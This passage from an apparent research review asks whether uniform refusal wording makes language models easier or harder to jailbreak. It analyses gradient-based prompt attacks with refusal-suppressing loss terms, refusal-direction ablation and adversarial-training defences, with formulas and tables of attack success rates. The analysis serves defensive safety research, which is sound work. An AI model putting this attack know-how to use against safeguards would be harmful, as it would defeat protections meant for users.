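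This point also weakens the case for varied wording. A high stable rank means that refusal activations spread over many directions, but not that any one of them is enough to produce refusal. Refusal that needed all eight of its directions would be more fragile than refusal that needed only one.

Wording and the decision to refuse may also be partly separate inside the model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 sets of requests that a model should decline or tends to decline, including harmful, unanswerable and incomplete ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, at similar rates. The choice of direction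 mainly affected how the model refused. This is only indirect evidence about stock phrases, because they compared different grounds for refusing, not different wordings of the same refusal.

If the symptom view is right, new phrases will bring little lasting benefit, and a model with late refusal and redundant mechanisms will resist attacks even if it keeps its old phrase. Coalson and Hong's training method comes close to testing this. They generated the training refusals with the original model because refusals from other models differ in tone and structure and, they say, hinder the formation of new mechanisms. The method therefore tries to rebuild refusal inside the model without training it on new wording.

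*ShallowDefend* (2026) also blames shallow training, but it keeps the decision near the start of the answer instead of moving refusal later. It replaces the refusal opening with an explicit assessment and a decision field that controls what follows. According to the paper, this removes the single point of attack. An attacker might still target the decision field, which is at least as predictable as a stock refusal.

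### Varied refusals and reasoned refusals

Proposals to make refusals less uniform often combine two changes. Varied refusals use different words on different occasions, while reasoned refusals include a rationale, which adds information about the request. Either change can be made without the other. A model could choose at random among 20 bare refusals, or it could begin every refusal identically and then give a specific reason. The reason can also be boilerplate, as when a model tells every user that "this kind of request" is illegal.

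The extended refusals of Abu Shairah and colleagues each contain a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a rationale. They differ from a stock refusal in four ways. They are longer, they include a reason, the explicit refusal comes later, and the opening words vary with the topic. If a model trained on such refusals resists ablation, any of these differences could be responsible.

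*Refuse without Refusal* separates some of them by keeping the requests the same and editing the target answers. The table compares the paper's main conditions with the other training refusals.

| Training refusals | Opening | Reason | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only (*Refuse without Refusal*) | Stock refusal | No | Jailbreak prompts |
| Statement, then reason (*Refuse without Refusal*) | Stock refusal | Yes | Jailbreak prompts |
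| Reason only (*Refuse without Refusal*) | Depends on the reason | Yes | Jailbreak prompts |
| Varied statement, then reason (*Refuse without Refusal*) | One of 15 refusals | Yes | None |
| Random template (Kang and colleagues) | One of 20 refusals | No | Jailbreak prompts, without a fixed-refusal comparison |
| Extended refusal (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Topic overview | Yes | Direction ablation |

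The second and fourth rows have the same reasons and differ only in the refusal statement, so comparing them would be the most useful way to assess the weakness view. The researchers compared them only on direct harmful requests and on harmless requests that look harmful. They did not run the varied model on their jailbreak benchmarks.

Their main concern was false refusal. They suggest that a model trained on a repeated statement learns to link it to superficial cues, such as the word "shoot", and then declines a question about how to shoot a good photo. This is a real drawback of uniform wording, but it is separate from security, because a model could stop making this mistake and remain just as easy to jailbreak.

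On the symptom view, adding reasons to refusals could help even though varying their openings would not. A base model can easily predict how a stock refusal continues, but it is less able to predict an explanation specific to the request. By the argument of Lyu and colleagues, the model would therefore have more to learn at later positions when trained on such explanations. It might still not learn to stop a harmful answer partway through, because the explanation follows a safe opening.

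### Where the views part

Five questions would separate the views, and experiments could answer each of them:

1. **Does an attack that pushes down refusals succeed less often on a model with varied openings?** The weakness view says yes. A fair test would use two models that differ only in their openings, and would give the attacker the full list of refusals for both.
2. **For the same number of training examples, does a model trained on one refusal decline more harmful requests than a model trained on many?** The protection view in its stronger form says yes, with or without an attack.
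3. **Does changing only the first token of the training refusals leave more refusals standing after ablation, and does the gain last when the attacker removes several directions?** The weakness view predicts at least the initial gain. The symptom view predicts that it will disappear unless the directions work independently.
4. **Can a model keep its stock refusal and still become much harder to attack?** The symptom view says it can, if the model learns to refuse late in an answer and through several independent mechanisms.
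5. **Do reasons help when the opening, the length and the position of the refusal stay the same?** If they don't, the benefit of extended refusals must come from one of the other changes.

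## Whether attacks on the prompt gain from predictable refusals

If uniform refusals are a weakness, an attacker should gain from knowing in advance how a model will refuse. For attacks on the prompt, whether this happens depends on the attack's objective. The original gradient-based attack does not use the wording of refusals. A later version does, and its success is the main evidence that predictable refusals help attackers.

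### Making agreement more likely

The attack of Zou and colleagues minimises L = −log a, where a is the probability that the model opens its answer with a chosen agreeing phrase. Its effect on refusals is easiest to see when the phrase is a single token. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token k in its vocabulary a score zₖ, and the token's probability is pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of L with respect to these scores is

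∂L/∂zₖ = −(1 − a) for the agreeing token, and pₖ for every other token.

To lower L, the attacker has to raise the agreeing token's score and lower every other token's score in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time, refuses in other ways 6% of the time and agrees 4% of the time. The gradient pushes the agreeing token up with a strength of 0.96, "Sorry" down with a strength of 0.90 and the other refusals down with a combined strength of 0.06. If the model instead split its refusals equally among twelve openings, the gradient would push each one down with a strength of 0.08 and still push the agreeing token up with 0.96. The attacker doesn't need a list of refusals, because the gradient automatically pushes the most likely ones down hardest.

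The objective covers only the opening because the rest of a harmful answer usually follows. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fed harmful answers to several Llama models one token at a time and measured log-perplexity, which is high when a model gives the next token a low probability. It was highest for the first token and fell below 2 after the second. From the second token to the eighth, the safety-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the harmful text about as much probability as its base version did, and sometimes more.

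But an attacker can change the scores only indirectly, by changing tokens in the prompt, which the network then processes. If all of a model's refusals depend on one internal signal, a prompt that weakens that signal will lower the scores of all of them. Uniformity inside the model could therefore matter to this attack, even though its objective doesn't include the wording of refusals.

### Making refusal less likely

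An attacker can also target refusals directly with the unlikelihood loss. Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token, and they added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted ones, such as words the model has just used. For a piece of text with probability q, the loss is

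U = −log(1 − q).

U is zero when the text is impossible and grows without limit as q approaches one.

Training normally minimises −log q to make text more likely, so a more obvious way to make text less likely is to flip the sign and minimise log q. The table compares this sign-flipped likelihood with the unlikelihood loss for a one-token refusal. The "push" is how strongly each loss lowers the refusal's score, which is q for the unlikelihood loss and 1 − q for the sign-flipped likelihood.

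| Probability of the refusal, q | Unlikelihood loss | Push | Sign-flipped likelihood | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |

The sign-flipped version pushes hardest when the refusal has almost disappeared, and hardly at all when the refusal is nearly certain, as a stock refusal is at the start. It also has no lower limit. Cutting the refusal's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers log q by another 4.61, although it changes fewer than one answer in a hundred. In an attack with several aims, the search could keep lowering its total loss by suppressing a refusal that no longer matters, while doing worse on its other aims. The same cut lowers the unlikelihood loss by only about 0.01, so the search gains little by continuing.

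If a model could only give one stock refusal or one agreeing phrase, 1 − q would equal a, and the unlikelihood loss would be identical to the older objective. They differ because a model can give other responses. Suppose it gives the stock refusal 90% of the time, the attacker's chosen agreeing phrase 1%, other openings that lead to a harmful answer 5%, and irrelevant text 4%. The older objective counts only the 1% as progress, while the unlikelihood loss counts all 10% that isn't the stock refusal. This helps an attacker when the chosen phrase is hard to elicit but another harmful opening is not, though the unlikelihood loss also counts irrelevant text as progress.

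Attacks that avoid a refusal often fail to produce a harmful answer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) ran the original gradient-based attack on two small models, fitting it separately to each of 22 prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B, all 22 answers avoided the usual refusal phrases, but only 11 were harmful. On Gemma-2-2B, 8 answers avoided the phrases and 3 were harmful. A variant that targeted the model's internal activations instead of a fixed opening raised the number of Gemma answers avoiding the phrases to 20, but only 6 answers were harmful. With so few prompts these rates are rough, but the gap is large in every case. It counts against the premise that a model kept from refusing will usually give a harmful answer.

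### The combined attack

Zhou and colleagues put the two aims together in *Don't Say No*, which first appeared in April 2024. In general form, their objective is

L = Σᵢ wᵢ [−log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)] + α Σᵣ [−log(1 − qᵣ)].

The sum over i raises the probability of an agreeing opening with tokens t₁, t₂, …, and wᵢ sets how much each token counts. The sum over r covers a list of refusals, where qᵣ is the probability of refusal r. α sets how much the refusals count relative to the agreement. If α is zero and the weights wᵢ are equal, this reduces to the older objective.

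Zhou and colleagues make a separate change to how the attack weights the tokens of the agreeing opening. The older attack weights them all equally, while theirs gives later tokens less weight, following a cosine curve. This makes sense whatever a model's refusals look like, because the first token of a harmful answer is the hardest to obtain and later ones follow more easily.

Zhou and colleagues compared the combined attack with the original on several open models, including three from 2023. On Llama 2, the combined attack succeeded clearly more often. On Vicuna and Mistral, both attacks succeeded on nearly every request, which left almost no room for improvement. In the version published in 2025, they also report success on datasets not used to fit the attack and on models whose internals they could not see.

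Zhou and colleagues also ran the attack without the refusal term, which could separate the effect of suppressing refusals from that of the new weights. They published this comparison only as a plot, so there is no exact figure for the refusal term's share of the gain. They attribute the higher success rates to the two changes together.

### From the attack to uniformity

Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker can gain from an objective that includes a list of refusals. They did not test the attack on a model with the same training but more varied refusals, so their experiment can't establish whether the combined attack worked because refusals are predictable, or how much of the gain would have survived if they were less so.

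Comparing the three models doesn't show whether predictable refusals help the attack either. The combined attack gained most on Llama 2, which is known for repetitive refusals, as we would expect if uniform refusals were a weakness. But the refusal term might have helped just as much on Vicuna and Mistral if they had been harder to attack.

The differences in success rate between the three models are very little evidence about the effect of wording. Llama 2 had the most repetitive refusals but was the hardest to attack, the opposite of what one would expect if uniform wording were a serious weakness in its own right. However, it also had far more safety training, which could probably outweigh such a weakness.

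### How much variety would cost an attacker

A simple calculation illustrates what varied refusals could achieve. Suppose that, on one prompt, a model agrees 4% of the time and divides the other 96% equally among some number of refusals, each with a different first token. In this table, "push" is the rate at which each loss falls as the agreeing token's score rises. The last column gives the probability that the agreeing token must exceed for greedy decoding to choose it.

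| Equally likely refusals | Push from the older objective | Push from the refusal term, one refusal listed | Push from the refusal term, all listed | Average number of refusals to collect before all have appeared | Agreement needed under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 22 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 72 | 5% |

When refusals vary, the refusal term is almost useless to an attacker who lists only one. Listing them all restores little of the push, because the term penalises each refusal separately and none is likely enough to incur much penalty. This supports the weakness view. But an attacker who penalises the combined probability of the whole list recovers the full push of 0.96, and the older objective supplies 0.96 throughout. Variety can therefore remove the refusal term's extra help, at least for a while,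 but it doesn't weaken the basic attack.

Compiling the list takes little effort. With 20 equally likely refusals, an attacker would have to collect 72 on average to see all of them. Real refusals are less evenly distributed, which makes the job easier because the ones an attacker misses are rare. If one opening accounts for 75% of refusals and ten others for 2.5% each, then after 100 refusals the openings not yet seen account for about 2% of the total, on average. Generating 100 short answers takes little time compared with searching for an attack prompt. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) allowed that search to run for up to 24 hours in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

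The last column of the table shows a weakness of varied refusals. Under greedy decoding, agreement only has to be more likely than the most likely refusal, not all the refusals combined. It needs more than 50% of the probability against a single refusal, but just under 5% against 20 equally likely ones. The model in the example already gives agreement a 4% probability, so a slight change in the prompt would make it agree every time. This applies only if the model spreads its probability over many openings to the same prompt. A model with one firm opening for each kind of request would keep the 50% threshold.

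All these figures are based on the assumption that an attacker can raise the agreeing token's score equally easily in every model. In real models, how easily an attacker can do this depends mostly on how the model learned to refuse.

### Training method and wording

Meade and colleagues tested whether an attack prompt fitted to one model also works on others, as Zou and colleagues had reported, and found that it mostly did not. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Prompts fitted to the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa.

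Meade and colleagues also found a large difference between training methods. Of their 13 open models, the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had preference training for safety, while others, such as Vicuna and Koala, had learned to refuse only from supervised examples. For each attack, they searched for one piece of added text that would work on 25 harmful requests at once, and repeated the search three times. They then measured how much the text raised the share of harmful answers, using a guard model rather than a list of refusal phrases to judge the answers.

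After only 100 steps of the search, the attack had raised the share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on the supervised models tracked, but had not raised it on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the finished attacks raised it by an average of only 4 points. Text fitted to the supervised models also worked on requests not used in the search, including requests for hate speech and for content on controversial topics.

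One of the supervised models comes close to separating the effect of wording from the effect of training. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on conversations to which they had added answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, to see whether it would inherit the chat model's resistance to attacks. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model was nearly as safe as the preference-trained models, and on average it gave fewer harmful answers than Starling-7B-β. But attacks succeeded against it as easily as against the other supervised models.

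The copy learned to refuse from the original's own refusals, so it probably used much the same words. If it did, wording can't explain why the two models, which share a base, differed so much in how well they resisted the attack. This is an inference, because Meade and colleagues did not measure how the copy opened its refusals. People had also tested the original extensively by trying to make it misbehave.

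Meade and colleagues' most controlled comparison doesn't show the difference. They trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same preference data twice, once with supervised tuning and once with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. Attacks broke both versions about equally fast and equally often. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for preference training to work properly, and they conclude that data and scale may matter as well as the method.

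Preference-trained models also have limited resistance to attack. Arditi and colleagues reported that an attack fitted separately to each request still broke the Llama 2 chat models about a third of the time. The success rates from Meade and colleagues are low partly because the attacker had to find one text that works on 25 different requests, which is much harder.

Even so, their results suggest a simpler explanation for what Zhou and colleagues saw. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every request against Vicuna, which had only supervised training. Llama 2, which had preference training, was the hardest of the three to attack. The Gemma models were also hard to attack, and the Gemma chat model that Qi and colleagues measured gave refusals at least as repetitive as Llama 2's. Among the older open models with both kinds of measurement, those with very repetitive refusals also strongly resisted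 attacks, probably because their developers did more safety training rather than because repetition protected them.

### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the wording of refusals and then run gradient-based prompt attacks on the resulting models. Labunets varied refusal openings, but the reported benefit is resistance to direction ablation, not to prompt attacks.

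The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with a single refusal wording and one with many, and attack both in three ways: with the older objective, with a refusal term that lists only the most common refusal, and with one that lists them all. If variety only makes the attacker do more work, the varied model should hold up better against the short list but not against the full list or the older objective. If it also holds up better against the older objective, variety must have changed more than the wording of its refusals.

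The researcher could create the varied model by rewriting the refusals in the training data, or by using the unlikelihood loss in training to lower the probability of the model's most common refusal, much as Welleck and colleagues did with repeated words. The second method could shift probability to harmful answers, so training would also have to make other refusals more likely.

In the nearest published work, Zhang and colleagues replace refusals with relevant, harmless answers, which changes more than the wording. They argue, much as the weakness view does, that training on a small set of refusals makes safety depend on a single direction that attackers can manipulate. In their method, a model rewrites each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping as much of the original wording as possible, and then answers it. That answer becomes the training target for the original request. A guard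 model filters out any pair that is still harmful.

Zhang and colleagues tested two models against six kinds of attack and report that attacks succeeded up to a hundred times less often than with earlier defences. But they also trained the models' internal activations to move away from harmful content during an answer, which could account for much of the improvement. They report that relevant answers worked better than plain refusals in a direct comparison. That comparison can't show the effect of varying the wording of refusals, because it replaced refusals with a different kind of response.

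Another related paper, *FalseReject* (2025), describes a dataset of answers with structured reasoning, designed to reduce false refusals. After fine-tuning on it, Qwen2.5-7B became harder to break with the gradient-based attack, and the other models were no easier to break than before. The new training data changed both the content of the answers and how they began, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning rather than the different openings.

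An ablation study in *Beyond Surface Alignment* bears more directly on the symptom view. The paper's defence trains Llama 3 8B on examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then turn to a safe one. When the researchers removed the harmful starts, the model became less resistant to the gradient-based attack. This changed where in an answer the model learned to become safe, rather than the phrases it used to refuse.

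## Whether standardised refusals make a model safer

The main evidence that uniform refusals protect a model comes from the nine-model comparison and the fine-tuning experiments in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*. However, the paper's tables give little support to its case for standardising refusals.

### The comparison of nine models

The researchers collected 510 prompts that a model should decline. The largest category was illegal activities, and others included invalid prompts and requests for confidential information. They sent every prompt to each model and had GPT-4o classify the answers. The refusal rate includes both flat refusals and refusals that came with analysis or advice. In a sample of 500 answers, GPT-4o and three human labellers agreed 99.6% of the time on whether an answer was safe.

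The researchers then counted how often each model used its three most common openings, as a share of all 510 answers. The last column of this table gives the same counts as a share of refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate | Top three openings, share of all answers | Top three openings, share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.5% | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.7% | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 91.8% | 71% | 77% |
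| Vicuna 13B | 87.6% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.5% | 74% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Vicuna 7B | 84.7% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.2% | 73% | 89% |

The paper emphasises Claude 3, which had both the highest refusal rate and the most uniform openings. But across all nine models, the correlation between the refusal rate and the paper's measure of uniformity is only about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none. With nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Without Claude 3, the correlation is about −0.18.

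The paper's measure also rises automatically when a model refuses more. Suppose two models begin every refusal with the same phrase and never use it otherwise. If one refuses 80% of the prompts and the other 95%, their phrase shares will be 80% and 95%, although their refusals are equally uniform. Dividing by the number of refusals removes most of this effect, and the correlation across all nine models becomes about −0.17. This correction is approximate because some answers that begin with a counted phrase may go on to comply. On the corrected measure, Vicuna 13B was as uniform as Claude 3 but refused seven percentage points less often.

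The paper's evidence is stronger within model families. Among the GPT models, and between the two Vicuna models, those with more uniform openings also refused more. The Llama 3 models fit less well, since the 8B model had the most uniform openings but the Instruct version refused one more prompt. Much of the pattern depends on GPT-4o, which had the lowest phrase share partly because the researchers counted two nearly identical apologies as different openings. Merging them would have brought another phrase into the top three and could have raised the share to as much as 69%.

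### Fine-tuning toward one phrase

An experiment that changes a model's refusals is better evidence than a comparison of models that differ in many ways. The researchers took 50 of each model's own safe answers, rewrote them to open with the same phrase and fine-tuned the model on them. They did this separately for three phrases. They also fine-tuned each model on 50 unedited answers from Claude 3. The table shows refusal rates and, in brackets, the share of answers that began with the most common opening.

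| Fine-tuning data | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% (50%) | 87.6% (59%) | 85.5% (60%) |
| Own answers, short apology | 88.4% (81%) | 88.6% (87%) | 89.8% (87%) |
| Own answers, mention of being an AI | 86.7% (90%) | 88.6% (87%) | 89.8% (62%) |
| Own answers, formal apology | 88.4% (84%) | 86.7% (83%) | 91.0% (83%) |
| Claude 3's answers | 92.9% (45%) | 92.9% (75%) | 92.7% (89%) |

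The researchers tuned nine models, each toward a chosen phrase. Eight refused more than before, and the average increase across all nine was 2.7 points. For Vicuna 13B, two phrases added only five refusals out of 510, and the third removed five.

The gains were not closely related to uniformity. The Vicuna 7B version that used one opening for 90% of its answers refused less than the versions that did so for 81% and 84%. Fine-tuning on Claude 3's answers raised the refusal rate most in all three models, even though Vicuna 7B's most common opening then made up a smaller share of its answers than before. The content of Claude 3's answers therefore probably mattered more than how uniformly they began.

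The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the researchers did not fine-tune any model on its own 50 answers with the original openings. Repeated training on safe answers might make a model decline more often whatever phrase the answers begin with, especially since the training set contained no harmless requests. The Llama results suggest that the training changed more than the opening phrase. All three tuned versions gave fewer flat refusals than the original, and their whole gain came from more refusals with analysis or advice.

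Even a real increase in refusals would not have shown that the models were harder to jailbreak, because the researchers ran no optimised attack. They also did not check whether the tuned models refused harmless requests more often.

### How one opening could resist an attack

Theory gives a better argument for uniformity than these results do. Under greedy decoding, an opening that agrees to the request only has to be more likely than the most likely refusal, not all refusals combined. The size of this effect is easiest to see in the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, because the difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

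Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives one refusal token a probability of 0.98 and a compliant token 0.01. The gap between their scores is ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. If the model instead divides the 0.98 equally among 14 refusal tokens, each has a probability of 0.07, and the gap falls to ln(0.07/0.01), or about 1.9. Now suppose that an attack raises the compliant token's score by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the model still refuses in the first case but complies in the second.

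The two models are equally safe under sampling. In both, the odds of refusal against compliance are 98 to 1 before the attack, and the compliant token is chosen about 7% of the time after it. The advantage of a single opening therefore depends on the decoding method. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for attacks and defences, used greedy decoding. Such a test could make a model with randomly varied openings look weaker than it would be in a service that samples its answers.

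Starting every refusal the same way also gives no extra protection against an attacker who tries again. If a model picks a compliant token 1% of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one about 9.6% of the time, however the model divides the remaining 99% among other tokens. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, reports a similar effect in a defended Llama 3 model. Raising the temperature barely changed the average attack success rate, but made it more likely that at least one of ten answers would be harmful.

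The gap also depends on how strongly the model favours one opening for a single prompt, not on whether it words its refusals the same way across prompts. If the model used 14 openings across different requests but gave one of them a probability of 0.98 on each request, the gap would still be 4.6.

### Adversarial training toward a fixed refusal

Some of the strongest defences against gradient-based prompt attacks train a model toward a single refusal. Mazeika and colleagues introduced one such defence, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). During training, they repeatedly attacked the model with a gradient-based attack and updated it to resist the resulting prompts. The training objective has three parts, which lower the probability of the harmful answer with an unlikelihood loss, raise the probability of a fixed refusal, and train the model on ordinary conversations.

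This table gives the success rates of attacks on R2D2, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, using HarmBench's 400 text requests. Zephyr 7B has the same base model as R2D2 but no safety training. In the rewriting attack, another language model repeatedly rewords the request in response to the target's answers. The branching version tries several rewordings at once.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
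|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based prompt attack | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Evolved handwritten jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting attack | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| Branching rewriting attack | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 resisted the attack used in its training much better than Llama 2 did, but was much easier to break by rewording requests. It had learned a single fixed refusal, so the refusal's wording cannot explain why some attacks worked so much better than others. Mazeika and colleagues point to how closely an attack resembled the one used in training. The content of the request also mattered. Without any attack, R2D2 complied with 1% of short, self-contained harmful requests but 48% of those that came with a supporting passage of text.

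In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) did adversarial training with far less computation. They slightly altered the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens instead of searching for tokens to add. They trained the model to refuse with the same short sentence every time. On Mistral 7B, the training cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 87.5% to 17.5%, but it cut the success rate of a rewriting attack only from 90% to 77.5%.

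Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave different results when trained on the same target sentence with two different objectives. After training with an objective like R2D2's, the rewriting attack still succeeded on 40% of requests, as often as before. After training with a preference objective, which compares the refusal with the harmful answer, the attack failed every time. A model with a fixed refusal can therefore strongly resist rewording, but the fixed refusal does not guarantee that resistance.

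The most useful control repeated the preference training on the original prompts, without the attacks. Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini still learned to prefer the fixed refusal over a harmful answer.

| Model | Before training | Change without attacks in training | Change with attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | −2.5 points | −52.5 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | +2.5 points | −25 points |

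The figures are success rates for the gradient-based attack on 40 requests, so a single request accounts for 2.5 points. These results are the best evidence that training toward a standard refusal does little by itself, and that exposure to attacks produced the resistance. But Xhonneux and colleagues did not report how uniform the resulting refusals were, so training without attacks may have changed the wording less than training with them. They also did not test a version with varied refusals.

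Later results also suggest that the range of attacks in training matters more than the refusal. *MixAT* adds reworded requests to the earlier method of training with altered token vectors. It keeps that method's loss functions and, unless it states otherwise, the rest of its design, so it presumably trained models to give the same refusal. On Qwen2.5 14B, the earlier method left 92.5% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack, while *MixAT* left 15%. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 82.5% and 25%.

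Success rates depend on how researchers run an attack, so individual figures need some caution. The rewriting attack broke the released R2D2 model on 48% of requests in HarmBench and 60% in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, but only 7.5% in *MixAT*. The gradient-based attack had little or no success in all three.

### The cost in harmless requests

A model trained to give a fixed refusal can lower its loss on every harmful request by making that one sentence more likely everywhere, including in response to harmless requests. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2's developers had to include ordinary conversations in the training data to stop the model from refusing everything.

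That precaution only partly worked. Xhonneux and colleagues gave R2D2 40 harmless instructions phrased like the harmful ones in its training data, and it answered 42.5% of them. It refused a direct command to tell a story but agreed when asked politely. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely, so it had partly learned to refuse a style of request rather than harmful content.

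Varying the refusal may reduce this problem. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models trained on the 15 varied refusals answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful than models trained on the boilerplate one. Training on the reasons alone helped more. Standardising refusals to make a model safer may therefore also make it less useful.

### Uniform and varied models under the same attacks

Akhondzadeh and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of uniform and varied models under attack, because they attacked the same models they had compared for variety. These included models trained with a template and models trained by self-distillation, which uses no template. The template method comes from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). It trains on a wide range of generated prompts, because earlier defences often failed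 when an attacker merely translated a request or put it in the past tense.

The table shows how often each model gave its most common complete answer to harmful requests, how many of 100 requests at least one attack succeeded on, and how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered. For Llama 3, it also includes results for two other defences that work on the model's internal activations.

| Model and training | Most common answer | Requests broken | Harmless requests answered |
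|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 0.03% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Template training | 99.66% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Self-distillation | 0.01% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Template training, then self-distillation | 99.89% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 2.37% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.78% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.56% | 98% | 79.2% |
| Template training | 99.74% | 47% | 42.4% |
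| Self-distillation | 4.75% | 8% | 44.0% |

How uniform a model's refusals are does not predict how well it resists attack. Among the defended Llama models, the two with the most varied answers were by far the easiest to break, but self-distillation produced a model that gave varied answers and was hard to break. The most resistant model was a self-distilled version of Qwen that gave the same answer 99.89% of the time. Self-distillation cut the share of requests on which attacks succeeded from 44% to 1% without making its answers more varied. This supports the symptom view's prediction that a model can keep its stock refusal and still become much harder to attack.

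Some of self-distillation's advantage on Qwen may come from a greater tendency to refuse any request, since the self-distilled model answered fewer harmless requests than the template-trained one. This is less likely to explain the result on Llama, where the two models answered harmless requests about equally often. Attacks on Llama succeeded on 47% of harmful requests after template training and 8% after self-distillation.

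Template training did have one advantage on Llama. Repeatedly sampling answers to unchanged requests eventually produced a harmful answer for 5% of them after self-distillation and for none after template training. That fits the argument that a model that has firmly learned a stock refusal assigns little probability to any other answer.

But the template-trained model did not refuse as firmly once an attacker changed the prompt. On Qwen, template training lowered the log-probability of harmful answers to the original requests by an average of 105.8 per token, compared with 0.83 for self-distillation. Yet the rewriting attack alone succeeded on 35% of requests after template training, compared with 3% after self-distillation. An attack changes the input from which the model computes its scores, so a large gap between refusal and compliance on the original request may disappear on the altered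 one.

The template-trained Qwen model also gave no direct refusals once Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. It complied in a minority of cases and otherwise mostly stopped or produced broken text. The self-distilled model still refused or redirected in a substantial share of cases, but less often as the supplied opening grew longer.

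## Whether repeated openings concentrate refusal inside the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can remove the refusal direction instead of searching for a prompt that works. The argument that stock refusals help this attacker depends on Labunets's theory that training on a repeated first token concentrates refusal in very few internal directions. Experiments on one small model fit the theory, but most of the results have other possible explanations.

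### How a shared first token pulls on the activations

The argument starts at the last layer. As shown earlier, the gradient of the first-token loss there is g = Wp − w_r, so training moves the layer's activation, h, toward the vector of the refusal's first token. For N training examples, the gradients form a matrix with one row per example:

G = (P − E)Wᵀ.

Each row of P contains the model's predicted probabilities for one example. Each row of E has a 1 in the column for the first token of that example's refusal and zeros elsewhere, and W holds the token vectors. If every refusal begins with the same token, the rows of E are identical and contribute the same term to every gradient. The rows of P can still differ, because a model that does not yet refuse would begin a recipe and a letter differently.

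Training changes a model's activations only by changing its weights. After one small step of size η on one example, the activation changes by approximately

Δh ≈ −ηJJᵀg,

where J describes how h responds to each weight. J depends on the prompt, so two prompts with the same gradient can still move in somewhat different directions. The theory requires these differences to be small enough for the shared pull to survive.

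### Why balance matters more than the number of openings

Labunets measures concentration with stable rank (sr), the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The sum is the total squared length of the rows, and the largest value is the part of that total along the strongest direction, so weak directions add little to the stable rank. For example, if the squared singular values are 10, 2, 1 and 1, the rows extend in four directions but the stable rank is only 1.4.

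As shown earlier, the stable rank of E, the matrix of first tokens, is N/max cₖ, where cₖ is the number of refusals that begin with token k, so for a given number of refusals it depends only on how often the most common opening is used. The earlier set of 80 refusals, with one opening used 60 times and ten others twice each, has a stable rank of only 1.33. Two openings used 40 times each would give a stable rank of 2. Replacing the ten rare openings in the first set with twenty that appear once each would leave its stable rank at 1.33. Adding templates would therefore raise the stable rank only if the developer also used the most common opening less often.

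With m openings, the highest possible value is N/⌈N/m⌉, where ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. This maximum equals m when the refusals divide evenly among the openings.

### From the last layer to the middle

The formula for G applies to the last layer, but ablation works best on directions from the middle of the network. In OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, the model Labunets studied, the most effective directions came from layers 7 to 10 of 16. The gradients from a varied set of first tokens must therefore still be varied after passing back through several layers.

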